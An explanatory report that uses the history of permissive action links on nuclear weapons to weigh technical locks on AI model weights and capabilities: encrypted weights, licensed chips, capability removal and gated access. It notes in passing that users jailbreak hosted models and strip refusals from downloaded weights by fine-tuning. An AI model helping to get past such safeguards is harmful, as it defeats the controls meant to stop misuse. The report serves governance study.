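# Technical locks on AI models: what nuclear weapon codes suggest about controlling model weights and dangerous capabilities

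## What it means to lock a weapon or an AI model

A technical lock on an AI model is a measure built into the model, its hardware or the service around it that stops people without permission from running the model or using some of its abilities. Governments and AI developers have proposed several such locks, largely because a powerful model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and because nobody can recall a copy once it is outside the developer's control. The closest precedent is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. President John F. Kennedy ordered such locks in 1962.

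*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, as a precedent for AI chips that would start a job only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures. The paper calls this scheme speculative and says it may be justified only in extreme scenarios. The precedent may not be encouraging, because the forces that had to use the weapon locks resisted them, and in some places the people responsible for the locks left them open. This raises the question of whether similar locks can meaningfully restrict who uses powerful AI, and for what.

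### Use control, safety and custody

People who look after nuclear weapons distinguish three jobs that are treated as one in ordinary speech. One is use control, which the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, defines as the measures that "facilitate authorized use of nuclear weapons but protect against deliberate unauthorized use". The word "deliberate" matters because use control is meant to stop someone who wants the weapon to work but has no right to use it, such as a thief or a disobedient officer.

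Safety deals with accidents such as fire, lightning, a crash or a dropped container. The Department of Defense limits the chance that a weapon detonates before it receives its arming signals to one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident. Engineers can work towards these limits because hazards like lightning do not adapt to the design of the bomb. A comparable figure for use control is much harder to defend because a thief can adapt.

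Custody means controlling who moves a weapon and who gets near it. It consists of guards, vaults, secrecy and staff vetting, along with a rule that at least two cleared people, each able to spot a wrong action, must be present whenever anyone has access. A PAL matters when custody has failed. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes it as a barrier against anyone who gets hold of a warhead. Some American weapons also have a disablement system, which lets a crew wreck essential parts without an explosion, or an active protection system, which senses tampering and destroys critical components with no human involved.

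The three jobs overlap in practice. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, calls use control and safety "inseparable" and requires designers to check any use-control feature against the safety requirements. The jobs are still worth distinguishing, because a vault does not protect a weapon from lightning and a switch that withstands lightning may do little to stop a patient engineer.

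The official definitions include measures that only delay unauthorised use. The 1996 manual covers measures that "prevent or delay" such use, and the Department of Energy's glossary entry for *Use Control* covers "precluding or delaying" a detonation while allowing timely authorised use. A lock that holds for some hours is useful if soldiers are on their way to take the weapon back. Sources differ on the number of people involved. The 2024 computing-power paper describes PALs as systems that require several authorised individuals, whereas the Department of Defense's definition mentions only a device and a prescribed code. Whether one person holds the code or several people hold parts of it is a matter of key management, meaning how an organisation makes, stores, shares out, changes and withdraws its codes.

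In discussions of AI, "AI safety" commonly covers misuse as well as accidents, and "security" can mean anything from a guarded data centre to an encrypted file. In nuclear terms, guarding the data centre is custody, and encrypting the file so that a thief cannot run it is use control.

### The always/never dilemma

A nuclear weapon must always work when the President orders its use and never work otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule, and the political scientist Peter Feaver called it a dilemma. According to the national security magazine War on the Rocks, this is because deterrence seems to require retaliation to be certain even after a surprise attack, while political control requires a weapon that stays inert without a lawful order. Any part that can block unauthorized use can also block authorized use.

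The W47, the warhead of the Polaris submarine missile, failed on the "always" side. A moratorium on nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 kept its designers from making it inherently safe against an accidental explosion, so they added a mechanical safing device, which later corroded. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, record that the mechanism would not complete its arming operation in a large number of the sampled warheads, so "a large fraction" of the W47s would be duds, and that the number was growing with age. The three worked at the Livermore laboratory and were arguing for continued nuclear tests, so they had a reason to emphasize such problems. But Livermore had designed the W47 and had little to gain from inventing a defect in it.

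The "never" requirement nearly failed in 1961, when a B-52 bomber carrying two multi-megaton bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), which draws on a declassified analysis by the Sandia weapons laboratory, the break-up pulled out safing pins and began the arming sequence in both bombs. A single switch, still set to "safe", prevented one bomb from detonating. In the other, the impact turned the same kind of switch to "armed" but also damaged its contacts, and that bomb had missed an earlier arming step.

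Goldsboro was an accident, so it is a matter of safety. The same dilemma arises when the danger comes from people. Blair and colleagues argue that after a limited nuclear strike, a president who fears losing contact with the forces has good reason to send out a universal unlock code so that crews can carry out later orders. Crews could then fire missiles without authorisation until new codes arrived, which often takes a full day at a missile base and longer for submarines, some of which need days or weeks to return to port. No such strike has happened, so the argument rests on procedures, but these are specific enough to make it persuasive. A 1959 Sandia study had made the general point more bluntly, describing safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages" when weapons are held at high readiness.

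### Model weights, and who holds them

An AI model uses a very long list of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The developer sets the weights by training the model on a great many examples. For a leading model this takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, but nobody has to repeat it to use the result. The weights are a computer file. Anyone with a readable copy and enough computing power can run the model and make any number of exact copies of the file. RAND, an American research institute, warned in 2024 that an attacker who obtained a company's weights would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

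Most people use a model through a hosted service and never handle the file. They send a request to the developer's computers through a web page or a programming interface and get an answer back. The developer can refuse a customer, watch for abuse, change the model quickly or withdraw it. This control is incomplete. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, pointed out in a 2024 report that users sometimes use prompts to get past a hosted model's safeguards, which is called jailbreaking, or remove the safeguards by further training where the service offers it.

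Someone who holds the file can run the model unmonitored on their own machines. They can also remove the developer's built-in refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. NTIA notes that fine-tuning takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. There are also good reasons to want the file. For example, a hospital can run the model on its own premises without sending patients' data to anyone.

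Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The best of these open-weight models trail the leading closed models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A developer can open a closed model at any time, but open models "cannot be retroactively closed", according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Even if a website takes the file down, people who already have it will go on sharing it. The French company Mistral AI released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another and no single party controls the distribution.

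The largest open models still need expertise and substantial computing power, more than a laptop has, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger from them to lie mainly with well-resourced actors. The weights are also only part of what a developer knows. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which can be isolated as "a single digital artifact", with the know-how of building models, which is spread over source code, documents and people's heads and can partly be given away in a brief conversation. The weights are therefore a definite object to lock, but locking them does not stop a rival with the same know-how from training a similar model.

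### Four places for a lock

**The weights file.** A developer can encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can decrypt and run them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this model locking and proposes that the chips encrypt the weights during training and that an oversight body grant the key for any use elsewhere. The lock would stop a thief who copied the file from running it, but the paper concedes that it would not stop misuse by people inside the approved environment. Such designs rely on confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted outside a protected area of the processor, and on attestation, a chip's signed statement of what hardware and software are running.

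A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into or attached to an AI chip that reports on or limits the chip's use. The mechanism most like a weapon lock is offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or slows until its operator obtains a new licence. This would keep someone who bought a smuggled chip from making full use of it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds chips that lock themselves if someone tampers with them, but acknowledges that such measures do not aim at perfect security. A basic offline licence limits computation regardless of which model the chip is running.

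**A capability inside the model.** A capability lock is a change to the model meant to make one ability, such as help with biological weapons, unavailable without authorisation, while the rest of the model works as usual. It would keep even someone who has the whole file from getting that help. It matters most for open weights, because no other lock is part of the file. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found evidence that filtering harmful topics out of the training data protects open models more robustly, but judged the techniques for such models immature overall. Filtering removes the knowledge instead of locking it, so it gives up the "always" side of the always/never dilemma for that ability, since no code can restore the knowledge for an approved biologist.

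Gated access is a lock on the service. The developer keeps the weights and offers the model, or its riskier functions, only to approved users. This would stop an unapproved customer from using the model at all, as long as the weights stay with the developer.

Each of the four can also fail on the "always" side. If a hospital's chips stop because a licence server is down, that is the same kind of failure as a submarine's warheads corroding, though less is at stake.

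### How a warhead differs from a model

A warhead is a scarce physical object, so its owner notices if someone steals it and can recover it. American policy is to regain control of a lost weapon immediately and by any means necessary. A lock that delays a thief is useful because it gives the owner time to act. Recovering a stolen copy of a model's weights achieves little if the thief has made another. Self-destruction also loses its effect, because an intruder who spoils one copy of an encrypted file can start again on the next. AI chips are closer to warheads in this respect because nobody can copy them like files, and *Superintelligence Strategy* compares advanced chips to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb.

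Nuclear weapons and AI models differ as much in how often they are used as in how easily they can be copied. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Miller and colleagues wrote in 1987 that a stockpiled weapon usually underwent fewer than ten nuclear tests in its development and service life. A PAL stays locked nearly all the time. A popular model runs day and night, so its lock has to open constantly for ordinary users, and every wrongful refusal denies someone a legitimate use. Constant use should reveal faults sooner than storage in a bunker does, but it also gives attackers plenty of practice.

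The remaining difference is ownership, which affects what "authorised" means. Nuclear weapons belong to states. In the United States only the president can order their use, a policy that *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces to a 1948 National Security Council decision. It is therefore clear whose authorisation a weapon lock should require. Model weights usually belong to a company that makes money by letting people use them. The company, its government, the government of the country where the chips are located and the paying customer may each have a view on who counts as authorised, and there is no settled rule for deciding whose view prevails.

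### The evidence

Five kinds of evidence, of unequal strength, bear on whether locks can restrict AI. Declassified records show how a real lock performed over decades for the people who had to work with it, although the inner workings of PALs remain largely secret and the differences above limit how far the lessons apply to AI. Cryptographic theory can establish what encryption guarantees under stated assumptions about who holds the key and what an attacker can access. Engineering studies work out how approved hardware or licensed chips might function, sometimes long before anyone builds them. Experiments on models directly test whether a locked capability stays locked. Observing controls now in force or in dispute takes in the customers, companies and governments that laboratory experiments leave out. The nuclear records are the oldest evidence and begin with weapons that had no locks.

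## Declassified records: why nuclear weapons got locks, and who resisted

In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander in Europe put the alliance's nuclear strike forces on Quick Reaction Alert. Allied fighter-bombers with German, Belgian or other European pilots stood on the runway with complete American bombs attached, ready to take off within minutes. None of the bombs had a coded lock. American law barred foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons, so the arrangement's legality depended on the American guards beside the aircraft, who had what officials called custody of the bombs.

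According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), the word "custody" appears nowhere in the Atomic Energy Act, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles seems to have been the first to use it, in December 1957, when he offered American warheads to the allies. NATO's military headquarters took it to mean enough American control that nobody could get at a weapon without "an act of force", but did not specify how much force.

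### The inspection of 1960

In November and December 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, went to see the weapons for themselves at 15 installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, travelled with them as a consultant.

Agnew told the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project in 2005 that he had found four armed allied aircraft on a runway, guarded by a single American soldier, eighteen or nineteen years old, with a rifle. Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the four pilots came out and got into their planes, and concluded that the arrangement was ridiculous. Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos* reproduces a passage in which the soldier answers that he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew tells him to shoot the bomb. Gizmodo quotes Agnew as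 saying "shoot at those things and don't worry about it". Agnew mentioned no such order in the 2005 interview, so it is less certain than the account of the lone guard.

The committee reached the same view of American control without relying on the anecdote. Its chairman, Chet Holifield, later called what he had seen "just a token custody", with the weapons turned over to friendly nations for all practical purposes. His subcommittee accused the State and Defense Departments of not complying with the intent of the law. In 1958 the Pentagon had assured Congress that it would keep the nuclear components apart from the aircraft and missiles that carried them. The 1960 alert order ended that practice, and the Pentagon did not tell the committee promptly.

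The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a grievance and may have overstated its case, but the executive branch came close to conceding it. *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records a committee staff member asking whether the government would publicise its custody rules for alert aircraft. Officials replied that giving more detail would be undesirable until permissive links, their name then for the coded locks, had made American custody "more effective".

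Agnew proposed an electronic lock inside the bomb that would block arming until it received the right code. Holifield recalled that the idea was to leave a master control with Americans in case someone seized the weapons, for example in a colonels' revolt. Agnew and Don Cotter, an engineer at the Sandia laboratory, built a rough prototype and demonstrated it to the committee. When a green light came on where Agnew had planned to announce a red one, the two men changed their commentary to match. "Didn't work but we didn't tell them", Agnew said in 2005. In its report of early 1961, the subcommittee recommended a permissive link on every weapon in NATO Europe.

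### Kennedy's order and Wiesner's four objectives

Large deliveries of warheads for allied forces stopped when John F. Kennedy took office in January 1961. The National Security Archive writes that Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, held them up until plans for the locks were in the works. They did not wait for the locks themselves. At the briefing in May 1962, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric told the committee that about 1,000 more warheads would go to Europe without locks, where there were already some 500. The number there for allied forces was therefore due to triple before the first lock arrived. Gilpatric admitted that Washington had put the cart before the horse, because it had committed itself to supplying the warheads when it sold its allies aircraft and missiles.

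Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962). The reasoning is in an attached memorandum by Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser. Wiesner listed four things a permissive link might be for, in order of increasing technical difficulty:

1. to guard against a single psychotic individual;
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
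3. to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces under high tension or in combat;
4. to keep an organised group or a foreign power from using weapons it had seized by force.

His claims for the equipment became weaker as the attacker became stronger. He thought existing precautions already dealt in part with the deranged individual, and that a lock would add "further and probably decisive protection". He claimed only that it would deter forces under stress. He left the legal requirements outside his review. He admitted that nobody could fully protect weapons held by an organised group or a foreign power without further development to make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. Agnew remained doubtful on this point more than forty years later. He said people with real access and enough time could bypass such a device, however clever its makers were.

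How hard it is to lock someone out depends largely on how much time they have. A lone officer on an airbase has minutes before someone stops him, whereas a foreign government can take a captured bomb to a laboratory and work on it for months. Someone who has copied an encrypted file of AI model weights is in the same position as the foreign government, because no one will interrupt the work.

Wiesner wrote that he had examined the best equipment available and how quickly it could go into the weapons. He left the choice of objective to the president as a matter of "broad policy considerations". The Atomic Energy Commission, which built the warheads, had estimated the cost of five programmes, each wider than the one before.

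| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Expected completion | Total cost (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $3 million |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8 million |
| III | All weapons assigned to allied forces, including the British ones | December 1963 | $10 million |
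| IV | Those in option III, plus American forces' weapons committed to NATO, except those on American delivery systems in Britain | March 1964 | $15 million |
| V | Those in option IV, plus American forces' weapons in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23 million |

Kennedy chose the widest option. More than half of its cost was for weapons that American forces would use themselves, although the programme had begun with worries about foreign pilots. One reason appears in Wiesner's list, which named American forces as well as allied ones as possible sources of unauthorised use. Diplomacy was probably another, because locks on German-flown bombs alone would have been hard to explain to the West German government. Holifield complained that summer and autumn about presidential advisers who wanted to treat every ally alike. The government had also taken two-stage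 weapons, the more powerful kind, off American alert aircraft when it decided not to give them to allied alert forces.

Wiesner said that the equipment "leaves something to be desired" and called the whole effort a crash programme. Some bombs could not easily take the new electromechanical lock, so they would get a mechanical combination lock in the interim. He had no specific hardware to propose for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield weapon so small that soldiers might carry it close to the front. He also recommended an improved electronic lock for all future weapons, "so that the option of a permissive link would always exist".

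### The objections

The armed services were, in Agnew's words, "tremendously opposed". He recalled that officers felt the locks showed a lack of trust in them and asked what would happen if the code never came.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the second complaint that September in a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). He was about to become NATO's supreme commander in Europe, where he would have to fight with these weapons if war came. He accepted that permissive links were useful in some places, but warned that a device that was hurried through and kept commanders from using their weapons effectively could leave American forces "disarmed in effect". He expected communications to be "tenuous" in a nuclear war, and did not want American troops to be unable to use their weapons because an explosion had destroyed the headquarters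 that held the code.

He had good reason to worry about communications. Holifield replied that his inspectors had found that one base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the supreme commander in Paris. Lemnitzer said that better systems would be working before the end of the year.

Agnew told the officers that crews were not supposed to go without an order anyway, so a code added no new requirement. Wiesner had similarly argued that headquarters could send a code wherever it could send the order to fire. These arguments are convincing as long as crews would wait for an order. They do not cover a commander whom the president has authorised in advance to fire some weapons on his own judgement, because a lock would stop him from firing unless he also held the code. According to the Department of Defense history, the new administration was studying that kind of delegation.

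Wiesner also replied that, if circumstances demanded, the president could release the number to the American custodian with the weapon, and the unit would "revert to the state of readiness and control that exists today". A lock therefore need not reduce readiness. But once the custodian has the number, the lock no longer restrains them, and a foreign pilot has only one person to coerce or persuade. Wiesner called the handling of the numbers "a communication and management problem". Most of what Lemnitzer feared depended on how commanders solved it, because who held the code determined whether the lock could stop nearly everybody or almost nobody.

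Lemnitzer's separate remark about haste had more merit than Wiesner allowed. Wiesner wrote that people now generally agreed the equipment was too simple to make the weapons less reliable. But the safing device added to the W47 warhead was also a simple mechanical part, and it corroded. The committee wanted some operational experience with the locks before the government fitted them to every system, which was sensible for any new weapon part. Industry opponents of chip rules have since raised the same worry, that a rushed control will fail the people who depend on the product.

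Holifield raised the committee's own objection, that the executive branch had gone "a little bit further than we had anticipated" by including weapons on American ships and wholly in American hands. He said a lock on these might cause an "operational obstruction or delay" for no benefit. He was at least partly retreating from the subcommittee's earlier recommendation to put links on all weapons in NATO Europe. He wanted links to protect against saboteurs and spies in host countries. Lemnitzer agreed that foreigners had no opportunity to get hold of weapons in strict American custody.

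They were right about the danger from foreigners, since a German pilot cannot take off with a bomb that is on an American carrier. But the argument assumes that foreigners were the only danger. A deranged American, or an American unit that has lost contact with its headquarters and believes the war has begun, has better access to American weapons than any foreigner. If those were serious possibilities, the weapons in American hands needed locks too, and the committee had left something out.

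### A slow roll-out

The Jupiter missiles were to get locks first, and in May 1962 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, expected work on them to begin that summer. During the Cuban missile crisis in October, the Jupiters in Turkey still had no locks. Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs tell the American commander there to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to launch them without the president's explicit permission. Agnew is supposed to have suggested the same solution to the sentry.

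In March 1963 the programme received the highest national priority, judging by the title of the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). That August, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision about Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, until a feasibility report was ready. The missile's codes later became a matter of dispute. In July 1964, the month before Wiesner's completion date, the Deputy Secretary of Defense wrote to Bundy about a modified installation plan, according to The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*.

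The work was still unfinished ten years later. Thomas Reed, a former Secretary of the Air Force, recounts in his memoir *At the Abyss* (2004) that in 1974, when two NATO members fought each other, the Secretary of Defense learned that many tactical nuclear weapons had no PALs and that some of the two countries' commanders wanted the weapons. Reed does not name the countries, but Greece and Turkey were in conflict over Cyprus that year. This was close to what the inspectors had feared in 1960, that allied officers would have a motive to take American weapons on their soil for a war that did not involve the United States. American custody held, but not because of locks, which many of the weapons still lacked. Equipping the remaining weapons took two more years.

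Peter Stein and Peter Feaver found in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987) that mechanical combination locks still protected about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1981. Wiesner had proposed such locks in 1962 as a stopgap.

The delay came partly from the difficulty of retrofitting old weapons, which Wiesner had predicted. The services' reluctance probably mattered too, because they had to give up the weapons for modification and then work with the codes, though the surviving orders from Washington are unlikely to show resistance in the field. Money does not explain the delay, since Wiesner thought the cost relatively small and a programme with the highest national priority is not usually held up for lack of $23 million.

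American naval weapons at sea went without PALs for decades, although Option V had included the bombs on carriers in European waters. The Navy's reasons were close to Holifield's: no foreigners had custody of the weapons, capture was unlikely, and radio contact with submarines was difficult. Some weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, had PALs, but these were used only ashore. Launching a missile from a submarine required several keys, announcements over the public address system and the participation of most people on board.

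This procedure may protect against one deranged officer as well as a code would, because he would need so many others to go along with him. It is much weaker against a captain and crew who all wrongly believe they should fire, because nobody aboard has a reason to refuse and nothing outside the submarine can stop them. The Navy was planning to add a coded control to its missile submarines by 1997, thirty-five years after Kennedy's order.

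### What commanders gained

One senior officer liked the idea from the beginning. Agnew remembered John D. Stevenson, an Air Force major general with a background in tactical aviation, explaining that locks would let him spread out his weapons without worrying about somebody using them, instead of keeping them together under guard. Dispersal mattered a great deal to such an officer because a few well-placed strikes could destroy weapons kept in one or two stores.

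This account relies on one man's memory of what another said, but it fits the politics of the time. Kennedy had held back warheads for the allies and released them once a plan for locks was under way, so the promise of locks allowed wider distribution before any hardware existed. The armed services eventually accepted the locks for the reason Stevenson gave.

A general who disperses his weapons because they have locks gives up some of the protection of keeping them in one guarded place. Whether the weapons are safer overall depends on whether the locks protect them better than the guards and walls they replace, and the declassified papers contain no such calculation. An AI developer could make a similar trade by relying on encryption to protect model weights in many customers' data centres, when it would otherwise have kept them in a few of its own.

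### Britain does without

Britain decided differently. In the 1960s, a call for "ironclad" control of British nuclear weapons led to plans for PALs, but the government shelved the plans after the Royal Navy objected that its officers could be trusted to obey orders. The government never fitted the locks to Royal Air Force bombs, and the Navy's weapons still had none in 2007, according to the World Socialist Web Site's summary of a BBC investigation (2007). The site is partisan, but its account of the Navy is consistent with what the Ministry of Defence said at the time.

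The BBC programme Newsnight carried out the investigation. Its producer, Meirion Jones, reported in *British nukes were protected by bike locks* that until the early days of Tony Blair's government the air force armed its nuclear bombs by turning a bicycle lock key. P. D. Smith (2007), in *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, gives the date as 1998. *British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2007), quotes the BBC's statement that there was "no code which needs to be entered or dual key system" to stop a rogue individual.

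The arrangement was more careful than the bicycle key suggests. The bomb was the WE 177, which both the air force and the Navy carried. John Walker's *A History of the United Kingdom's WE 177 Nuclear Weapons Programme* (2019) describes the procedures the Navy drew up around 1970 for its own WE 177s. Each ship was to keep the arming keys, with the tables for checking that an order was genuine, in a safe inside another safe, and no one could open them alone. The stated aim was political control. In nuclear surety terms, this is custody of the key as well as the bomb, and it would have considerably hindered one disloyal officer. It would have done much less to stop a thief who already had the bomb, because someone with tools and time could bypass a simple key switch without much difficulty.

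Trust in officers was enough for Britain but not for the United States, most likely because Britain did not hand its bombs to foreign pilots. British crews flew them in British aircraft, so the legal and political problem that had prompted the American programme never arose. The risk of seizure remained, however, because Britain kept some of its WE 177s in Cyprus and West Germany. Walker also records a plan in the 1970s for British Jaguar aircraft with WE 177s to take over a strike role in Germany from Phantoms that carried American bombs. Kennedy's order had covered American weapons assigned to allied forces, but it could not apply to British bombs. The same air force would therefore move from weapons that were supposed to have coded locks to weapons that had none, with no less danger of theft on a German airbase.

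The Ministry of Defence answered the BBC report with a statement about submarines, which by 2007 carried all of Britain's nuclear weapons. AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) quotes the ministry as arguing that launching a Trident missile takes a coordinated effort by key members of a crew of 150, who must first be satisfied that the prime minister gave the order, and that PAL-type safeguards were therefore "not relevant". A spokesman added that the government tested and audited its controls. The American Navy had earlier made the same argument, which has the same strength and weakness in both cases. It does not defend the air force bomb, which one person with the key could arm.

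The submarines' freedom was also deliberate. Newsnight reported that British policy was to let them fire without an order from London, so that an enemy could not escape retaliation by destroying the government first. A code held only in London would have defeated that purpose. Britain had settled the always/never dilemma in favour of "always" and relied on the crew to recognise and deal with a rogue commander.

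Agnew distrusted any system of control that relied on custody alone. A Pakistani brigadier once assured him that Pakistan's weapons were under good control because the army kept the warheads apart from the missiles. Agnew thought this was worse, because someone with a pickup truck could drive off with a detached warhead. He wanted the United States to help India and Pakistan fit locks to their weapons. But in 2005 Linton Brooks, who then ran the American nuclear weapons programme, told him that government lawyers considered such help a breach of the Nonproliferation Treaty.

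## Declassified records: open locks, weak locks and the handling of codes

The locks on US nuclear weapons did not always keep people out. The people in charge of the locks sometimes left them open, early locks were weak enough for a skilled intruder to bypass, and even a strong lock protects a weapon only while the right people hold the code. These faults have different causes and remedies, and the most famous case, the Minuteman missile, is evidence of only one.

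### Eight zeros

By the late 1960s the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense for most of that decade, believed that they had coded locks, and in January 2004 he told Bruce Blair that he had personally seen to it. Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 according to Jacobson's *Q&A* (2018), replied that the locks were there but that everyone knew the combination. McNamara answered that he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

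Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, blamed Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran the missiles, for quietly setting the locks to eight zeros. It did so because it worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock delaying a proper order. As part of the launch checklist, crews had to make sure that nobody had dialled in another digit by mistake.

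The House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether the Minuteman code had been eight zeros, and the answer became public in January 2014. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* quotes the Pentagon as saying that a "code consisting of eight zeros has never been used to enable" a Minuteman. Blair (2015) quotes the same sentence with the words "enable or launch". Enabling a missile only makes it ready to accept a launch command. According to Commonplace Facts (2020), a popular history blog, the Pentagon also said that two control centres must send the launch command, using codes they do not store.

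Blair responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. Under the edition in force in June 1973, crews left the eight dials of the launch-enable panel at zero "under normal conditions". To fire, a crew member turned a switch to "enable", and the checklist had no step for entering a code. The March 1978 edition has such a step, and Blair found no earlier reference to unlock codes in the series, which goes back to 1962.

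The two sides were partly disputing different claims. The Air Force denied that eight zeros had ever served as an enabling code. That could be literally true. In the 1973 manual, turning the switch makes a "secure code" available, so the zeros may have been only a dial setting, with the real code already in the equipment. But in the sentences quoted, the Air Force did not deny that the dials stood at zero or that a crew could once enable its missiles without receiving anything from headquarters, which was what alarmed McNamara. Blair's manuals also have a gap, because "normal conditions" presumably means peacetime alert. His evidence that the dials stayed at zero during a launch is therefore the absence of a checklist step for changing them and the memories of former crew members, including his own.

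Strategic Air Command's declassified history of 1977 shows that crews before then had everything they needed to enable their missiles, whatever the digits of the code were. In the passage that Blair quotes, its historians recorded a plan to end each control centre's "independent launch capability by removing the launch enable code", so the centres must already have had the code.

The Minuteman panel only determined whether the missile would accept a launch command, so it did not protect a warhead removed from its missile. Blair's 2004 essay calls the panel a PAL, but it was not one, because a PAL keeps the warhead itself from arming. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) lists separate codes for missiles and warheads in a modern launch order.

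Even with the codes set to zeros, one man could not start a war. Launching a Minuteman normally takes four officers turning keys in two separate centres, though Lewis and Tertrais note that in some circumstances two officers in one centre can launch up to fifty missiles. Kennedy's 1962 order covered weapons committed to NATO, so the Air Force probably did not violate it by leaving missiles in American silos unlocked, though doing so went against its spirit.

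### Why real codes came in 1977

Blair's 2004 account of the change centres on terrorism. After leaving the Air Force, he had urged the service, by letter and through Congress, to treat the locks as a barrier against terrorists who seized a control centre. In 1977 he and Garry Brewer published an article calling for the locks to be activated, and the Air Force activated them that year.

Strategic Air Command's own history gives a more mundane reason. The Command had long wanted to save money by using fewer Minuteman crews. The remaining crews would be on alert more often, so the Air Force decided to let one of the two officers nap during a shift. This conflicted with the rule that nobody may have access alone. According to Blair, crews had already been sleeping on duty, and the Air Force had ignored it. To permit the practice, the Air Force needed a technical barrier to replace the second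 watcher.

Under the programme, called Rivet Save, technicians removed the enabling code from the control centres and installed a new panel that worked only with a code sent as part of the launch order. According to the history, the purpose was to prevent an unauthorised launch "while one crewmember slept". An internal account from the following year is better evidence of motive than a campaigner's recollection, though outside pressure may have helped. The Air Force accepted the lock, much as commanders in Europe had, because it let them do something they already wanted to do.

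The new code made up for the sleeping officer, and it could also stop two officers who agreed to fire. It depended less on crews following rules, which they do not always do. Air Force records for 2009 to 2013, released through a freedom of information request, list nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving nuclear weapons, some of them intentional violations of safety rules.

McNamara's mistake is as relevant to AI as the zeros are. He knew the equipment had been installed and assumed it was working as a lock. In a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) wrote that defence secretaries and presidents "often floundered in the dark" because of secrecy. An AI company's board could make the same mistake if it heard that the weights on every server were encrypted but did not ask how many engineers had the key.

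### Weak locks and their replacements

Strategic Air Command's panel was open by choice, but a capable person with time could get past the first locks on weapons in Europe even when they were closed. An undated Energy Department sheet on the President and the Bomb website says the mechanical combination locks were meant to prevent unauthorised use "in the intended mode", which doesn't cover other modes. Some artillery shells, demolition charges and short-range missiles still had these locks when the department wrote the sheet, some time after the department was created in 1977.

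| Lock | Code | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three digits at first, later up to five | Later versions let two people each hold part of the combination |
| Category A | Four digits | Electromechanical switch, for missiles |
| Category B | Four digits | A crew could operate it from an aircraft cockpit |
| Category C | Six digits | Locked up after a limited number of wrong tries, as some late category B locks did |
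| Category D | Six digits, with six working codes | Different codes could open different groups of weapons; others served for training or to disable the weapon |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Disabled the weapon after repeated wrong tries |

Category D's six-digit codes are harder to guess than category A's four-digit codes, but by less than the extra digits suggest. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values and a six-digit code has a million, so guessing would have been 100 times harder if only one code worked. Because any of six codes could unlock a category D weapon, a random guess would succeed about once in 167,000 tries, which is about 17 times harder than for category A. Limiting the number of tries matters more than lengthening the code. Without a limit, someone who could enter a four-digit code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 in about 28 hours.

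The designers worried less about someone guessing the code than about a serious intruder ignoring it and interfering with the lock, so they moved the lock from the outside of the weapon to deep within it. In 1961 scientists at the Livermore laboratory gave up on building an indestructible lock and began work on a weapon that would become useless if someone tampered with its lock. By 1964 they had shown that this could work, and designers later built the feature into weapons with category D and F locks. These weapons have to go back to the factory after a tampering attempt. This work was the further development that Wiesner had told Kennedy would be necessary.

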